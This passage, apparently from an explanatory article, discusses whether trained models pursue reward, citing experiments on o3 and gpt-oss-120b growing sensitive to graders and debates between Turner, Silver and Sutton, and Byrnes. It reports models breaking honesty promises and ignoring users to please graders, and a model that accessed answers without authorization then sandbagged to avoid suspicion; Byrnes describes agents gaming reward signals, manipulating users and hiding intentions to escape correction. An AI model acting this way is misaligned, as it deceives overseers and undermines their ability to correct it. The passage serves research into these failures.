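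Turner concedes that he expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though not as their main goal. An agent that trains on many different tasks might develop a general interest in reward, because the tasks have reward in common. He also wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when a language model learns from text before it learns from reward. This gap is significant because such a model has learned about rewards and graders from text before reward training begins, so that training can strengthen its thoughts about them.

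In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the essay, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions are compatible if most of those algorithms plan or learn values, in which case the disagreement is about which algorithms developers will use.

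### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the developers another, and the other set reversed the preferences. A model whose only goal is to satisfy its developers should behave as they prefer in both cases.

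They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
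|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, the later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their response to conflicts between other authorities changed little, so the training seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in particular. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

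Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after training that rewarded it for cheating on one kind of test. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, so the cheating went along with a broader tendency to follow graders' preferences.

Some models acted on this interest without any invented documents. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model knowingly ignored the user and gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues cite a more elaborate case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

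These results count against a strong version of Turner's view, in which trained models rarely think about reward, but they don't show that such models are like AIXI. Turner's test makes an agent choose between reward and completing a task, but in the promise experiment, breaking the promise also completed the task. The case of the even number is closer to Turner's test, but Højmark and colleagues say they picked it as a striking example. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

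### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton think that human judges limit what an agent can learn. A judge usually rates an answer before anyone has tried it, so the agent can't discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. For example, an expert may like a cake recipe on reading it, but asking the people who ate the cake would be more useful. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. Possible signals include exam results, heart rates, energy consumption and the strength of a material.

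No single signal suits every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a user's goal into a combination of signals. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks for help with fitness, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The agent maximizes the combined signals, while the network adjusts the combination to maximize the satisfaction that the user reports. Silver and Sutton call this optimization at two levels. They argue that people could correct a bad reward function this way before it did serious harm, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

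The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) disagrees. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that a capable agent would exploit each of these signals. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. At three steps per second, the tracker would record about 259,000 steps a day without the user getting up. The agent could also force the user to exercise, or bribe the person who marks the Spanish exam. Rewarding steps also makes the mistake that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes, since steps are valuable mainly because walking usually makes people fitter.

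The user would notice the paint shaker and complain, and the network could then give less weight to steps. But Byrnes argues that if every available combination of signals leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. Making the user's satisfaction the final measure doesn't help either, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it, just as AIXI could pressure or manipulate its teacher into giving reward.

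Byrnes accepts that developers can fix many such failures by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again. He expects this to keep working until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it intends to do. Silver and Sutton's method therefore depends on the user noticing a problem before the agent can prevent a correction. Byrnes offers examples, not a proof, for his claim that every combination is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

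### Which conclusions about AIXI carry over

Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a learned model of the world that predicts the effects of their actions, including the reward. Such an agent would be much closer to AIXI than a language model trained only with policy gradients. This difference largely determines how far the theory of AIXI applies to a trained system.

AIXI tampers with its reward channel because it predicts that tampering will bring more reward, and it chooses actions by that prediction alone. A model trained with policy gradients may neither predict reward nor choose actions by such predictions. It may clean a floor simply because earlier rewards strengthened cleaning. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead but, because of this difference, considers that irrelevant to the systems developers actually train. Those systems might still tamper with their reward, but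 no theorem shows that they would, so the claim needs evidence, such as o3's growing sensitivity to graders.

The two kinds of agent also behave differently when the rewards stop. After developers end a model's training and deploy it, it keeps the habits it learned even though it receives no more rewards. If AIXI became certain that every future reward would be 0, all its actions would have the same value, so it would have no reason to clean.

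A faulty reward process is a problem for policy-gradient learners as well as for AIXI. If a teacher approves of a floor with dirt under the rug, the approval makes a policy-gradient learner more likely to hide dirt, just as it leads AIXI to expect more reward for hiding dirt.

Language models trained with rewards also depend on a prior, though in a different form. AIXI may never test an action that its prior makes unattractive. A language model gets no direct feedback on answers it never writes, and its earlier training on text determines which answers it is likely to try. Developers who choose that text therefore influence what the model can learn from rewards.

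A planner that predicts reward is more likely to share AIXI's interest in the reward channel. But Byrnes points out that many planners judge a plan by a learned estimate of value, which training adjusts to match past rewards, rather than by the reward the plan would bring. He compares this to a person whose learned values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent might refuse to tamper with its reward for the same reason. It might also pursue something its designers never rewarded, and if it plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, a low reward afterwards will come too late to prevent this.

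MC-AIXI has no such learned estimate, because it adds up the rewards in its simulated futures directly. It pursues reward as AIXI does, but in noughts and crosses it can only choose one of nine squares, and no choice affects how the program calculates its reward.
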